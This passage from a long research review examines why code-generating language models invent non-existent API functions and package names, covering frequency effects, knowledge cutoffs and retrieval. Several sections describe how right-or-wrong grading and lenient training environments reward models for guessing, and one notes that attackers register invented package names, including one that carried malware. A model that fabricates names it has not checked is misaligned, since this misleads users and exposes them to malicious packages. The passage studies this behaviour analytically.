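| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 79.02% | 22.67% | 5.24% | no breakdown |

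The percentages imply that 267 of the tasks used rare APIs. GPT-4o's 38.58% therefore has a margin of error of about 6 points, much smaller than the 55-point gap between common and rare APIs.

The last column is the share of calls that failed multiplied by the share of failures that called something non-existent. Jain and colleagues broke down the failures for the largest model in each of five families, and 53% to 59% of them were calls to non-existent APIs. The full invention rate is higher than the column shows, because some calls to real methods had made-up parameters. The breakdown groups these with calls that left out a required argument, so GPT-4o's invention rate on rare APIs can only be narrowed to between 33% and 53%. On common APIs, 6% of its calls failed for any reason. It therefore made things up at least five times as often when calling rare APIs as when calling common ones.

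The counts are most informative for StarCoder2-15B because they come from its own training data, The Stack v2. It failed on 43% of the medium tasks even though that data contained the method's name at least 11 times, so facts seen only once cannot explain those failures. Results from the DeepSeekCoder models suggest that capacity matters. Between 1.3 and 33 billion parameters, the share of valid calls rose by 11 percentage points on common APIs, 47 on medium ones and 30 on rare ones. If this trend has continued, today's much stronger models may do well on APIs that were difficult for GPT-4o, and the sharpest rise in invention rates may now occur among rarer APIs.

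Like StarCoder2-15B, the models that Maninger and colleagues tested on web endpoints were all base models, so reinforcement learning cannot have caused their inventions either.

### Functions that exist only in private code

Functions inside a company's own projects are an extreme case, because public pretraining data normally contains no examples of them. In *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had four open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters complete 200 code snippets from an internal Huawei project. Half of the snippets called third-party libraries and half called functions specific to the project. On average, the models hallucinated 12.75% of the third-party calls and 85.25% of the project-specific ones. These figures include misused APIs as well as non-existent ones, so they overstate how often the models invented APIs.

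The larger models did only slightly better than the smaller ones on this project, unlike in CloudAPIBench. This makes sense if the larger models' advantage on cloud APIs came from remembering more public code, since they could not have memorized names that were never published.

Wrong names can come from following a common naming convention. In one open-source Java project, a class called `Reaction` stores a true-or-false value named `react`, and the method for reading it is `willReact`. CodeLlama-7B, a coding model from Meta, followed the usual Java convention and wrote `getReact`. A human programmer who hadn't seen the class definition might well make the same guess, but would probably open the file first. The models in the Huawei test couldn't open the file, so we can't infer from the 85% rate what they would have done with that access.

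### Putting the missing knowledge in the prompt

StarCoder2-3B's large gain from documentation came from a CloudAPIBench test in which the retriever always found the right method. An API specification, which lists the method's name and its required and optional arguments, raised the share of valid calls from 41.80% to 86.82%. The full documentation, about 13 times as long, raised it to 88.75%.

Giving StarCoder2-3B the method's name alone raised valid calls only to 52.73%, so about 34 points of the 45-point gain from the specification came from adding the arguments. The model could often copy the right name and still get the call wrong. The 45-point gain shows that the model lacked information about these APIs, but much of that information was about arguments, so the gain doesn't measure a fall in invented method names.

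In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on four less common Python libraries and on Pandas, a very popular data analysis library. Four models had to complete a line of code so that it produced a given output. On Ibis, one of the less common libraries, the average pass rate rose from 19% without documentation to 74% with the right page. On Pandas, it rose from 56% to 91%. These gains are inflated because each page contained the example from which the task was made. In a separate test on 133 functions from another library, Ivy, where the examples did not match the tasks, the pass rate of the strongest of the four models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, rose from 56% to 83%.

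Models still make some errors when given the right documentation. None of the four models could correctly use `ewm_std`, a function with eight parameters in the Polars library, with its page in the prompt. In the Huawei study, 44% of project-specific calls were still wrong when the prompt listed valid APIs. *To See is Not to Master* compared prompting with fine-tuning on private libraries. Prompts containing the specifications and source code of exactly the required functions did not consistently work as well as fine-tuning on practice exercises. Failures that remain after a model has seen the documentation therefore don't prove that it has a habit of guessing, because it may lack practice with the library.

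Retrieval has had more mixed results for package names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters by asking them to recommend packages for 4,000 tasks, split equally among Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. Adding five entries retrieved from the registry to the prompt reduced the average share of invented packages from 29.7% to 18.1%. The share fell by 11 percentage points in Python, 23 in Ruby and 25 in Rust, but it rose by 13 in JavaScript, where seven of the eight models got worse. For Google's Gemma-1B, it rose from 34% to 61%.

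CloudAPIBench's specification test likely had a clearer result than the package test because of differences in the tasks and in what the models were shown. Model size does not explain the difference, since StarCoder2-3B is about as small as the models in the package test. StarCoder2-3B saw the one right answer and had to write one call, whereas the package models saw five candidates that might not have suited the task and could list any number of packages. Djire and colleagues suspect that the JavaScript result reflects a problem with the npm index or the retrieval settings. The package test is therefore mainly a test of a retrieval system, and a poor result is weak evidence that the models already had the knowledge they needed.

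Djire and colleagues wrote each task from the description of one of the 1,000 most popular packages in its registry, so every request had at least one well-known answer. In the baseline results, the models still invented about 30% of the packages they named. Long lists contributed heavily to this rate. In Rust, Qwen-1.5B invented 63% of all the packages it named, but the average share per response was only 40%. A model that keeps adding to a list may run out of packages it knows.

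Djire and colleagues also corrected an error that can hide a link between how common an API is and the invention rate. Some earlier studies counted Python's built-in modules, such as `os` and `json`, as invented because they are not in the PyPI registry. In Djire and colleagues' data, this mistake inflated Python's invention rate by up to 9.4 points. Because built-in modules are among the most common, the mistake adds false inventions where the true rate should be lowest.

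### Results from newer models

Studies from 2026 confirm that models still invent names, but they give less information about frequency than CloudAPIBench does. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that about 20% of the packages in generated Rust code were invented, with no consistent difference between commercial and open models. Larger open models did not do substantially better. In Djire and colleagues' data, by contrast, the larger model in each of three families had an invention rate 18 to 20 points lower than the smaller one. Size seems to help on some tasks and not others, so the DeepSeekCoder trend on cloud APIs cannot be assumed to hold for package names.

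*Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) used 15,000 prompts to measure how often 12 models and agents invented the names of skills, which are add-ons that users can install for AI agents. The rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5.4-mini to 62.0% for the coding agent OpenCode running Ministral-3 8B. A low rate does not necessarily mean better knowledge, because a model can also lower its rate by refusing requests. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), which tested package names, found that GPT-5.4-mini refused 32% of requests, compared with 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

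*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no gradient for medical codes. It had models attach standard codes to medical terms and checked whether the codes existed. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the rate of invented codes was only −0.04. Medical codes are closer than API names to the random answers in Kalai and colleagues' theorem, so frequency ought to matter at least as much for them. But the study counted frequency in its own dataset, and a concept that is common there might have a code that rarely appears in pretraining text. The result therefore does not refute a gradient based on pretraining frequency, though it does show that counting in a convenient dataset may miss one.

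### What else could produce the gradient

Rare APIs might be harder to call. To control for this, Jain and colleagues chose methods so that the number of required arguments was spread evenly within each frequency band. Argument count is therefore unlikely to explain the 55-point gap. They did not report matching the bands for name length, how closely the name follows convention, or how clearly the comment describes the method. Some rare methods are also recent releases, so the effects of rarity and age are partly mixed.

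The frequency count is biased towards names that are easy to guess. It includes any function with the same name in files related to the provider, even if the function belongs to a different service, so a generic name such as `delete_message` can collect more unrelated matches than a long, specific one. Some of the apparent effect of frequency may therefore come from how easy the name is to guess.

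The libraries in Chen, Chen and colleagues' study show how much names can matter. The table gives the average pass rate of the study's four models when they had no documentation.

| Library | GitHub code files that import it | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis | 14,800 | 19% |
| Ivy | 30,500 | 41% |
| Polars | 42,800 | 18% |
| GeoPandas | 84,500 | 22% |
| Pandas | about 5.3 million | 56% |

Pandas is far more common than the others and has the highest pass rate. Among the other four, the models did about twice as well on Ivy as on GeoPandas, even though nearly three times as many files import GeoPandas. Ivy provides a single interface to machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, and its functions resemble theirs, so a model trained on a lot of PyTorch code can guess many of Ivy's names. Pass rates are only a rough guide to invention, because misuse of a real API also counts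 as failure. Still, predictions based on import counts alone would have badly underestimated how well the models would do on Ivy.

Models probably also practise most with common libraries during reinforcement learning. Developers can build training tasks more easily from projects that install cleanly and come with tests, and such projects tend to use popular libraries. An agent might therefore call Pandas correctly partly because wrong calls to Pandas failed during training. This practice can't fully explain why models do better with common APIs, since StarCoder2-15B had a 64-point gap between common and rare cloud APIs without any reinforcement learning. But it could widen or narrow the gap in a trained agent. Researchers could test this by leaving some common libraries out of the training tasks. If the agent still rarely invents functions from those libraries, its knowledge of them came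 from earlier training.

### Why the model does not look the name up

CloudAPIBench shows where models' knowledge is weak, but it was not designed to show whether they would check a name before using it. Each prompt ends mid-line, just after `client.`, and GPT-4o was also told to return only the call, so every model had to write a name from memory. In the earlier formula, the benchmark fixes *g* at 1 and measures *w*.

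However, Jain and colleagues found that calls were much more likely to be valid when the lowest probability the model had given to any token in the method's name was higher. They then built a system that added documentation only when this probability was below 0.8 or the method was missing from their index. With GPT-4o, the system retrieved documentation for 3% of tasks on common APIs and 51% of tasks on rare ones. The share of valid calls on rare APIs rose from 39% to 55%, although the retriever found the right page only half the time.

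A model that invents a rare API may have information about its own uncertainty and fail to act on it. Post-training could weaken that information or change how well the model uses it. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. The same may not have happened with API names, but it is one way training could increase guessing without making the model forget anything.

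Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because tests mark answers only as right or wrong. If a model is 40% sure of a method's name, a guess is worth 0.4 points on average and "I don't know" is worth nothing. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the guess would be worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and declining would be better. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, including SWE-bench, which tests models on real software problems.

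That argument explains why a model seldom says it does not know, but not why an agent with a search tool fails to search. If searching would raise the chance of a correct call from 40% to 80%, right-or-wrong grading also rewards searching, as long as wrong calls fail. Search loses its advantage only if it uses up limited time or tokens, if it rarely finds the answer, or if the environment accepts invented calls anyway.

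Giving current models a way to check names does not reliably stop them from inventing names. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had an invention rate of 49.4% with a built-in search tool and an instruction to verify names before giving them. The rate does not show whether the model skipped the search or misread the results. To find out, researchers would have to record every search and compare how often the model searched for common and rare names. If it rarely searched for either, it would have a problem with checking, regardless of any gap in its knowledge.

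## Invention rates and knowledge cutoffs

A model's pretraining data doesn't include functions released after its knowledge cutoff. If missing knowledge causes invention, a model should invent names more often when a task needs an API released after its cutoff. For a model with a later cutoff, this increase should begin with APIs released later. Models do perform worse on recent APIs, but most studies count all failures together, including those that don't involve an invented name.

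### The discontinuity test

The simplest test compares APIs released shortly before the cutoff with APIs released shortly after it. The two groups should be equally popular, because otherwise a difference between them could reflect popularity rather than release date. Researchers could measure popularity by counting how many public projects use each API a year after its release. They can't use counts from the training data, because every API released after the cutoff would have a count of zero.

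Even if the knowledge-gap explanation is right, invention may not jump suddenly at the cutoff, because examples of a new API take time to accumulate in public code. If programmers publish 10 examples of an API each month, an API released a year before the cutoff has about 120 in the pretraining data, enough to count as common in CloudAPIBench. One released a month before the cutoff has about 10 and would count as rare. Invention should therefore rise gradually across APIs released in the last year or so before the cutoff, then level off for those released later.

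Comparing two models gives a sharper test. Suppose one model has a cutoff of January 2024 and a newer one has a cutoff of January 2025. APIs released during 2024 are new only to the older model. The newer model is probably better at coding in general, but its advantage on APIs from before 2024, which both models could have seen, gives an estimate of that. The effect of the cutoff is then

(older model's invention rate − newer model's invention rate, on APIs from 2024) − (the same difference on earlier APIs).

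Suppose the older model's invention rate is 30% on the 2024 APIs and 10% on the earlier ones, and the newer model's rates are 12% and 6%. The newer model's advantage is then 18 points on the 2024 APIs and 4 points on the earlier ones, so the effect is 14 points. APIs released after January 2025 provide a check because neither model has seen them, so the newer model's extra advantage should disappear.

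### Failures before and after the cutoff

The programming language Rust suits this kind of test because it has a new release about every six weeks. In *RustEvo^2*, Liang, Gong and colleagues (2025) turned 588 changes to Rust's standard library and 15 popular packages into programming tasks. They tested five models with cutoffs between October 2023 and July 2024. The models passed 56.1% of tasks based on releases from July to October 2023, but 32.5% of those based on releases from September 2024 to January 2025.

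Missing knowledge may not explain the whole 24-point gap. When the prompt included information about the changed API, the models passed 70.9% of the earlier tasks and 41.4% of the later ones, so the gap grew to 29.5 points. Liang and colleagues suggest that models make better use of information about APIs they have already seen. The later tasks may also be harder. Across the whole benchmark, models passed 66% of tasks on newly stabilised functions but only 38% of tasks on functions whose behaviour changed while their signature stayed the same, and the two periods may contain different mixes of these tasks.

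The comparison also leaves out the releases that would show whether the break moves. Rust 1.74 to 1.80 came out between November 2023 and July 2024, after the cutoff of OpenAI's o1-mini but mostly before DeepSeek-V3's. If missing knowledge matters, o1-mini should do worse on these releases than its results on older ones suggest, and DeepSeek-V3 should not.

Cipollone and colleagues came closer to a discontinuity test in their study of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They separated stable APIs, which did not change in any release they tracked, from evolving APIs, which maintainers added, removed or changed. They dated each release relative to each model's stated cutoff. For models whose cutoff fell within the tracked period, the average score on evolving APIs dropped by 4.8 points across the releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. Scores on stable APIs stayed flat.

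This decline starts early, which is consistent with examples accumulating gradually. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did worse on evolving APIs in newer releases, even though their cutoffs were later than every release in the benchmark. Cipollone and colleagues therefore attribute the decline to how much code used each version by the time of training, not to the cutoff. Results on the stable APIs show that newer releases are not harder in general, but the stable and evolving APIs are poorly matched in popularity, since a function unchanged for years has had longer to accumulate examples. The score also combines correct names with correct parameters, so it is not an invention rate.

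Comparing GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.4 is a rough version of the two-model test. On PyTorch tasks where the model had to name a function from its description, accuracy rose from 84% to 92% on stable APIs and from 55% to 86% on evolving ones. More recent training data would produce a larger gain on evolving APIs. However, stable APIs had less room for improvement, and OpenAI may also have changed other parts of the training.

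Release dates are also an imperfect guide to what a model knows. *NovelAPIBench* (2026), which studies how coding models learn new APIs, includes some APIs from before a model's cutoff because they are still difficult for the model. Restricting one of its tests to APIs released or modified after a model-specific boundary left 241 of the 348 tasks. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) uses 328 Python problems about library versions that models have already seen, so failures on it show confusion between versions, not an effect of the cutoff. Recency seems to matter only slightly for package names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, the invention rate was 5.4% on one set of recent prompts and 4.8% on the matching all-time set.

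### Outdated calls, invented calls and admitted ignorance

A model that does not know a new API can write an outdated call, invent a name or say that it does not know. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the task called for `first_chunk_mut`, a Rust method that became stable in March 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had an April 2024 cutoff, used an older pattern with a manual length check and an unsafe pointer conversion, which works and contains no invented names. A model trained only to predict code would often do the same, because the older pattern is more common in its data. Failures can therefore rise after a cutoff even if the model does not invent more APIs.

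The table shows how models in Cipollone and colleagues' study answered when they had to name an evolving PyTorch function from its description.

| Model | Correct | Real but wrong function | Function from another release | Invented function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.0% | 10.1% | 0.6% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5 | 52.7% | 8.0% | 0.2% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.8% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 0.3% | 5.0% |
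| GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 8.0% | 0.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.8% | 9.9% | 0.5% | 9.7% |

On this task, the three oldest models invented functions far more often than they chose a real but incorrect one, and they almost never named a function from another release. Outdated knowledge was more visible in parameters. When GPT-5.1 had to recall full PyTorch signatures that had changed between releases, 12.2% of the parameters it listed belonged to another release and 26.3% did not appear in any release. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 6.3% and 6.5%.

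GPT-5 invented more functions than the older GPT-4.1, which is hard to explain by newer training data. Post-training could be responsible, but a simpler explanation is that the test may have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage by allowing no reasoning before the answer, since OpenAI had trained the model to reason.

Models can also invent names when they are told that an API has changed. *Hallucination Inspector* gave two open models 51 snippets of Android code with deprecated calls and told them which new method to use. Qwen2.5-32B failed on 32 snippets, and 26 of its failed answers contained invented names. Codestral failed on 36, with invented names in 21. In one example, the model had to replace a call that set an audio player's stream type. It wrote `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, a nonexistent constant that combines words from the old and new interfaces. Android has had the new interface since 2014,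 so a knowledge cutoff does not explain the error.

The table does not show how often models admitted ignorance, because the benchmark did not measure it. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured it for news instead of APIs. It asked models 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025 and told them to write "I don't know" if they did not know. An algorithm found the dates at which each model's accuracy dropped. For events after the last drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of questions and Grok-4 declined 77%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32%, although its answers scored an average of 0.19 out of 2.

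All three models knew little about these events, so the difference probably comes mainly from how their developers trained them to respond. The experiment on strict and lenient environments could use new APIs in a similar way. If an API came out after the cutoff and its name is hard to guess, nearly every unchecked call to it will be wrong. In the earlier formula, *w* is then close to 1 for both trained models, so any difference in their invention rates comes mostly from *g*, how often they write a call without checking.

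Stating the library version in a prompt does not necessarily make a model look up the API. Cipollone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool and a reasoning budget for 16,444 PyTorch tasks, each with the required version in the prompt. The model never used the tool, possibly because every release in the test was older than its knowledge cutoff. But when tested without search or reasoning, it failed to name the right function in 23% of the tasks on evolving APIs.

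### How *Importing Phantoms* counts new packages

Krishna and colleagues count any package that first appeared after a model's knowledge cutoff as invented. Where the cutoff is unknown, they apply a fixed 90-day rule. They measured invention rates from 0.22% to 46.15% across models and programming languages. They did not report how much of each rate came from packages registered after the cutoff and how much from packages that nobody had ever registered.

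Under this definition, an earlier knowledge cutoff can raise a model's invention rate, because packages that first appeared after the cutoff count as invented. Suppose two models recommend the same 1,000 packages, of which 30 have never existed and 20 first appeared during 2023. If one model has a January 2023 cutoff and the other a January 2024 cutoff, their invention rates would be 5% and 3%.

Researchers can't use this definition in a discontinuity test because it counts every package registered after the cutoff as invented. The invention rate for those packages would be 100% whatever the model knew. Even an agent that found a new package by searching and recommended it correctly would count as having invented it.

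Separate counts for packages never registered and packages registered after the cutoff would fix most of this problem. The second group would need closer inspection, because it could include lucky guesses, names that an attacker registered after seeing a model invent them, and packages the model had learned about.

### Uncertain cutoff dates

Stated cutoffs are not precise enough to place every API on the correct side. Cipollone and colleagues give August 2025 as the cutoff of Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, give May 2025. For six of their ten models, Wang and colleagues had to ask the model because its developer had not published a date. Models can be badly wrong about their own cutoffs. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Grok-4 for its cutoff, it gave November 2023, but it answered questions well for dates up to late 2024,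 in line with its developer's stated cutoff.

The cutoff dates that developers publish can also mislead. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy dropped in September 2023, although OpenAI gave its cutoff as mid-2024. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped twice, in February 2023 and December 2024, and only the later drop was close to its official cutoff. A study that treated everything before December 2024 as equally familiar to Claude Sonnet 4 would miss the earlier drop.

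*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) explains why a model's knowledge can be older than its training data appears to be. It measures how well open models predict monthly versions of about 5,000 Wikipedia articles. The RedPajama model predicted versions from 2019 best, although its training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia. This happens because new web crawls contain many old pages and deduplication misses near-identical copies. Public code has the same problem, since old tutorials and copied projects remain online after a library changes.

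An incorrect cutoff can also make real knowledge look like invention. Wang and colleagues had models solve 1,000 Stack Overflow problems and note the version of each library they imported. The researchers could not match the version to a published release in about 11% of these library uses, and in 92% of those cases the version had never been released. For instance, the models often wrote `opencv-python==4.8.0`, although the real releases have a fourth number, as in 4.8.0.74.

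Six models also named NumPy 2.2.5, which came out in April 2025, after their listed cutoffs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had extrapolated the number from earlier releases. But for one of the six, Kimi-K2.5, the listed cutoff of April 2024 came from the model's own output. Pęzik and colleagues found that its predecessor, Kimi-K2, could answer questions about events up to January 2025. Kimi-K2.5 came out in January 2026, so its training data may well have included the real NumPy release.

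### Pinned dependencies

Reinforcement learning can also teach outdated calls. Developers often build training tasks from real software projects and run them in containers with pinned dependencies, which are the exact library versions the project used at the time. If a project pins version 1 of a library and version 2 renames a function, the new name causes an error during training, while the old name passes the tests and earns a reward. The model then learns to prefer the old name, even if it had learned the new one in pretraining. A strict environment does not prevent this, because the new name does not exist in the installed version.

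Public projects often use old library versions. Cipollone and colleagues examined about 70,000 Python dependency files from GitHub and found that many pinned versions were well behind the latest release, some by several years. These projects can supply both pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks, so a model may learn the same outdated calls in both stages.

Wang and colleagues' results fit either pretraining or reinforcement learning as the cause. The median version each model chose came out 9 to 31 months before that model's listed cutoff. Qwen3.5-397B's listed cutoff was 13 months later than Qwen3-235B's, but its median version was only three months newer. Wang and colleagues attribute the lag to training data that contains more examples of older versions. Reinforcement learning in old containers could produce the same lag, and their study did not compare models before and after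 that stage.

Counting outdated and invented calls separately would help to distinguish these causes. Calls to names that never existed fail in a container with old libraries, so training there should encourage outdated calls but discourage invented ones. If a model invented more names after reinforcement learning, old library versions would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers could investigate outdated calls by comparing a base model with the agent trained from it, using functions renamed after the containers' library versions came out but well before the pretraining cutoff. If the base model wrote the new names and the agent wrote the old ones, post-training would be responsible. Testing a checkpoint saved just before reinforcement learning would show whether that stage caused the change. No published study has made this comparison for pinned dependencies, or compared invention rates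 for equally popular APIs on either side of a cutoff.

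## Package names that models from different companies all invent

If models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all write the same non-existent package name, the name probably comes from something they have in common. The four companies train on overlapping public text, but each runs its own reinforcement learning. A lenient environment at one company could reward an invented name, but separate environments are unlikely to produce the same name by chance. They could, however, all reinforce a name that pretraining had already made every model's first guess. A shared name is therefore better evidence of where the name came from than of how later training affected it.

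### How many names models share

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) examined 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code generated by 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Of the distinct invented names, 81% came from only one model each.

The 81% figure counts against the shared-data argument, because the 16 models included three GPT models, four CodeLlama models and three from DeepSeek, and models in one family presumably learned from much the same text. But each name counts equally in that figure, whether it appeared once or hundreds of times. Spracklen and colleagues also took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. That name recurred all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. A name that a model writes once and never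 again will usually look unique to that model, even if other models would occasionally write it too.

In March 2024, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado asked four models from OpenAI, Google and Cohere roughly 48,000 programming questions. The four models had 215 invented package names in common.

Aleksandr Churilov repeated the 2024 study on newer models in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (corrected fourth version, November 2026). Churilov gave Spracklen and colleagues' prompts to Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and collected 199,840 responses. The share of invented packages among all package mentions ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, was at 4.80%, so the gap between open and commercial models had closed among these leading models.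 The gap remains for small models. In tests by Djire and colleagues, open models with up to 8 billion parameters invented between 18% and 48% of the packages they recommended.

The 2024 and 2026 rates are not fully comparable. Spracklen and colleagues got most of their package names by asking each model which packages its code or the task required, while Churilov extracted names from install commands and import lines. Asking a model to list packages gives it more chances to invent one.

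Of the 2,282 distinct names that at least one model invented, all five invented 104, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These 104 are under 5% of the distinct names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%, so they would be a large part of the invented names a user encounters.

For each pair of models, Churilov divided the number of invented names they shared by the number of distinct names the two invented in total. The average over all pairs was 0.219. If two models' lists are equally long, an overlap of 0.219 means about 36% of the names on each list also appear on the other.

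Chance would produce far fewer names common to all five models. If each model had picked 700 names at random from the 2,282 (Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 605), about 6 would have appeared on every list. The real pool of plausible names is much larger, so the overlap expected by chance is even smaller. However, the models all answered the same prompts, about half of which came from a language model that had rewritten descriptions of popular packages as coding tasks. A prompt that closely describes a real package may lead every model to reconstruct its name from the description and make the same mistake.

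### Why the shared set shrank from 127 names to 104

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported 127 shared names. For those versions, Churilov had checked names against package lists from 2025 and had counted some correct import lines as inventions. For the fourth version, Churilov queried the live registries on 7 and 8 November 2026, using two independent methods for each registry in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as missing only if both methods failed to find it in both rounds.

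If a package did exist, Churilov compared its creation date with when the model wrote the name. He still counted 25 names as invented because they were registered afterwards, within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware.

The old list actually contained 139 names, because the stored data held 121 from PyPI rather than the 109 reported. Of the 35 that dropped out, 26 were correct module names for real packages with different names, as `cv2` is for `opencv-python`. Five belonged to packages that already existed, one came from a parsing error, and Churilov could not classify the other three.

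Counting correct imports as invented especially distorts a study of overlap, because good models all write the same correct imports. These made up 21% of the PyPI names on the old shared list but only about 2% of all the PyPI names that earlier versions had counted as invented. A careless check therefore inflates the shared set much more than the overall rate.

### Informal names and overextended conventions

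Churilov suggests that some shared names come from public text that contains the wrong name. Tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by its module name or a nickname, and models from different companies learn from the same misleading examples when they are trained on those pages. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving Protocol Buffers, Google's format for structured data. Python programmers import it as `google.protobuf`, and a model asked to install it may turn that path into the name of a package that does not exist.

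Models may also apply a naming convention where it does not hold. On npm, an organisation can publish packages under its own prefix, called a scope, which starts with `@`. Ember, a framework for building web applications, uses names of the same form for modules inside its main package. Importing `@ember/service` works in an Ember project, but npm has no package of that name. A model that has learned the npm convention may tell the user to install `@ember/service` from npm. Outsiders can't register the name, because the scope belongs to the Ember organisation.

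Four of the 16 shared npm names are Ember modules, and they account for 148 of the 209 mentions in that group. Some of those mentions may be correct code, because Churilov's rule for removing module names applied only to Python, and a valid import in an Ember program would still have counted as an invention. The Ember names also fit both explanations, since the models' training data includes many uses of `@ember/service` in real code as well as thousands of real scoped packages.

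In Rust, models seem to agree most when they use a real name in the wrong role. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* divided invented packages into real Rust modules that a model had treated as packages and all other names. The average overlap between models was about 0.44 for the modules and 0.16 for the rest. Shared training text would produce this gap, because the module names appear in every model's training data, while a name that a model assembles itself can vary. But half of the ten most frequent names in the study look like standard Rust types with a stray letter attached, which may be a parsing error. Parsing errors recur across models just as correct imports do, so the overlap figures need the kind of check that Churilov applied.

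In 2024, models invented package names more often in JavaScript than in Python, 21.3% against 15.8%, but all five models in Churilov's data did worse in Python, by 2.3 to 3.5 points. This reversal also fits an explanation based on naming. Churilov suggests that the models have learned npm's conventions better than Python's, where package names mix several styles and often differ from module names. The two studies also extracted names differently, which could have contributed to the reversal.

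### What else companies have in common

Besides pretraining text, distillation could spread invented names from one company to another, because it trains a model on another model's outputs. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest overlap of any pair, sharing 344 of 1,005 names (0.342). Churilov could not tell whether shared data or similar naming patterns were responsible, and drew no conclusion about whether either company had used the other's data. Fine-tuning sets used by several companies could also spread invented names, as could reinforcement learning environments built from the same open-source projects.

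Names can also pass from one model to another through the public web. Lanyado found that the public documentation of a research project at Alibaba included instructions for installing one of the invented packages. Whether a person or a model first made that mistake, later models could learn it in pretraining. A model's pretraining data may therefore include the results of another company's post-training.

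Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an overlap of only 0.176, the second lowest of the ten pairs. If each company's own training determined which names its models invent, two models from the same company should agree unusually often. The low overlap suggests that having the same developer is not enough to make two models invent the same names, though this is only one pair. It also counts against the shared-data explanation, since Anthropic presumably trained both models on much of the same text.

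In larger samples covering other subjects, models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on two multiple-choice leaderboards. On one with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. After accounting for accuracy, coming from the same company added only about 2 points to this rate, and about 7 on the other leaderboard, which had 349 models. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

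Given these results, company-specific training is unlikely to be the main source of shared errors, but training methods used across the industry could still be. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made strongly correlated errors on 568 forecasting questions. It offers three possible reasons: overlapping data, preference training that converges on similar habits, and similar architectures.

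An experiment with base models comes closer to separating the stages. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about concepts that do not exist and answer one another's questions. The models picked the intended answer 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the question writer had first composed a paragraph about the concept, which the answering model did not see, they picked it 86% of the time. Recent base models such as Mistral 7B also beat chance, so models can agree on made-up content without any post-training of their own. Models from before ChatGPT did not, including the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. One possible reason is that newer pretraining data contains text written by chatbots, which would again make the stages hard to separate. Nobody has published the equivalent test for package names, which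 would be to give Churilov's prompts to base models from several companies.

### Why overlap does not explain the guess

Overlap helps explain which wrong name a model writes, but not how often it writes a name without checking (*g* in the earlier formula). Churilov asked for code in a single response and gave the models no search tool, registry or terminal, so they could avoid naming a package from memory only by declining or by writing code that did not need one.

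DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared more invented names than any other pair of models, but DeepSeek V3.2 declined or returned no usable code for only 2% of prompts, compared with nearly a third for GPT-5.4-mini. As a result, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest invention rate per response, 2.15%, despite having the highest rate per package mention. Churilov ran it with minimal reasoning, which may account for some of its refusals. Still, models that have learned similar wrong names can differ greatly in how readily they answer, and post-training is a likely cause.

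Shared names are therefore compatible with the lenient-environment explanation. Suppose pretraining makes the same wrong name the most probable continuation in five models. If their developers then train them in environments that accept any plausible package, all five will write the name more often and will still share it. The overlap would look the same if none of them had gone through reinforcement learning.

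### Tracing invented names to training text

A more direct test is to look for the invented names in the pretraining data. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) searched for Python packages that eight models had invented while answering Stack Overflow questions. Only OLMo has public training data, so for the other models they searched public web text that might resemble the developers' data.

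| Model | Text searched | Invented names found in it |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dolma, its own training data | 28 of 73 (38%) |
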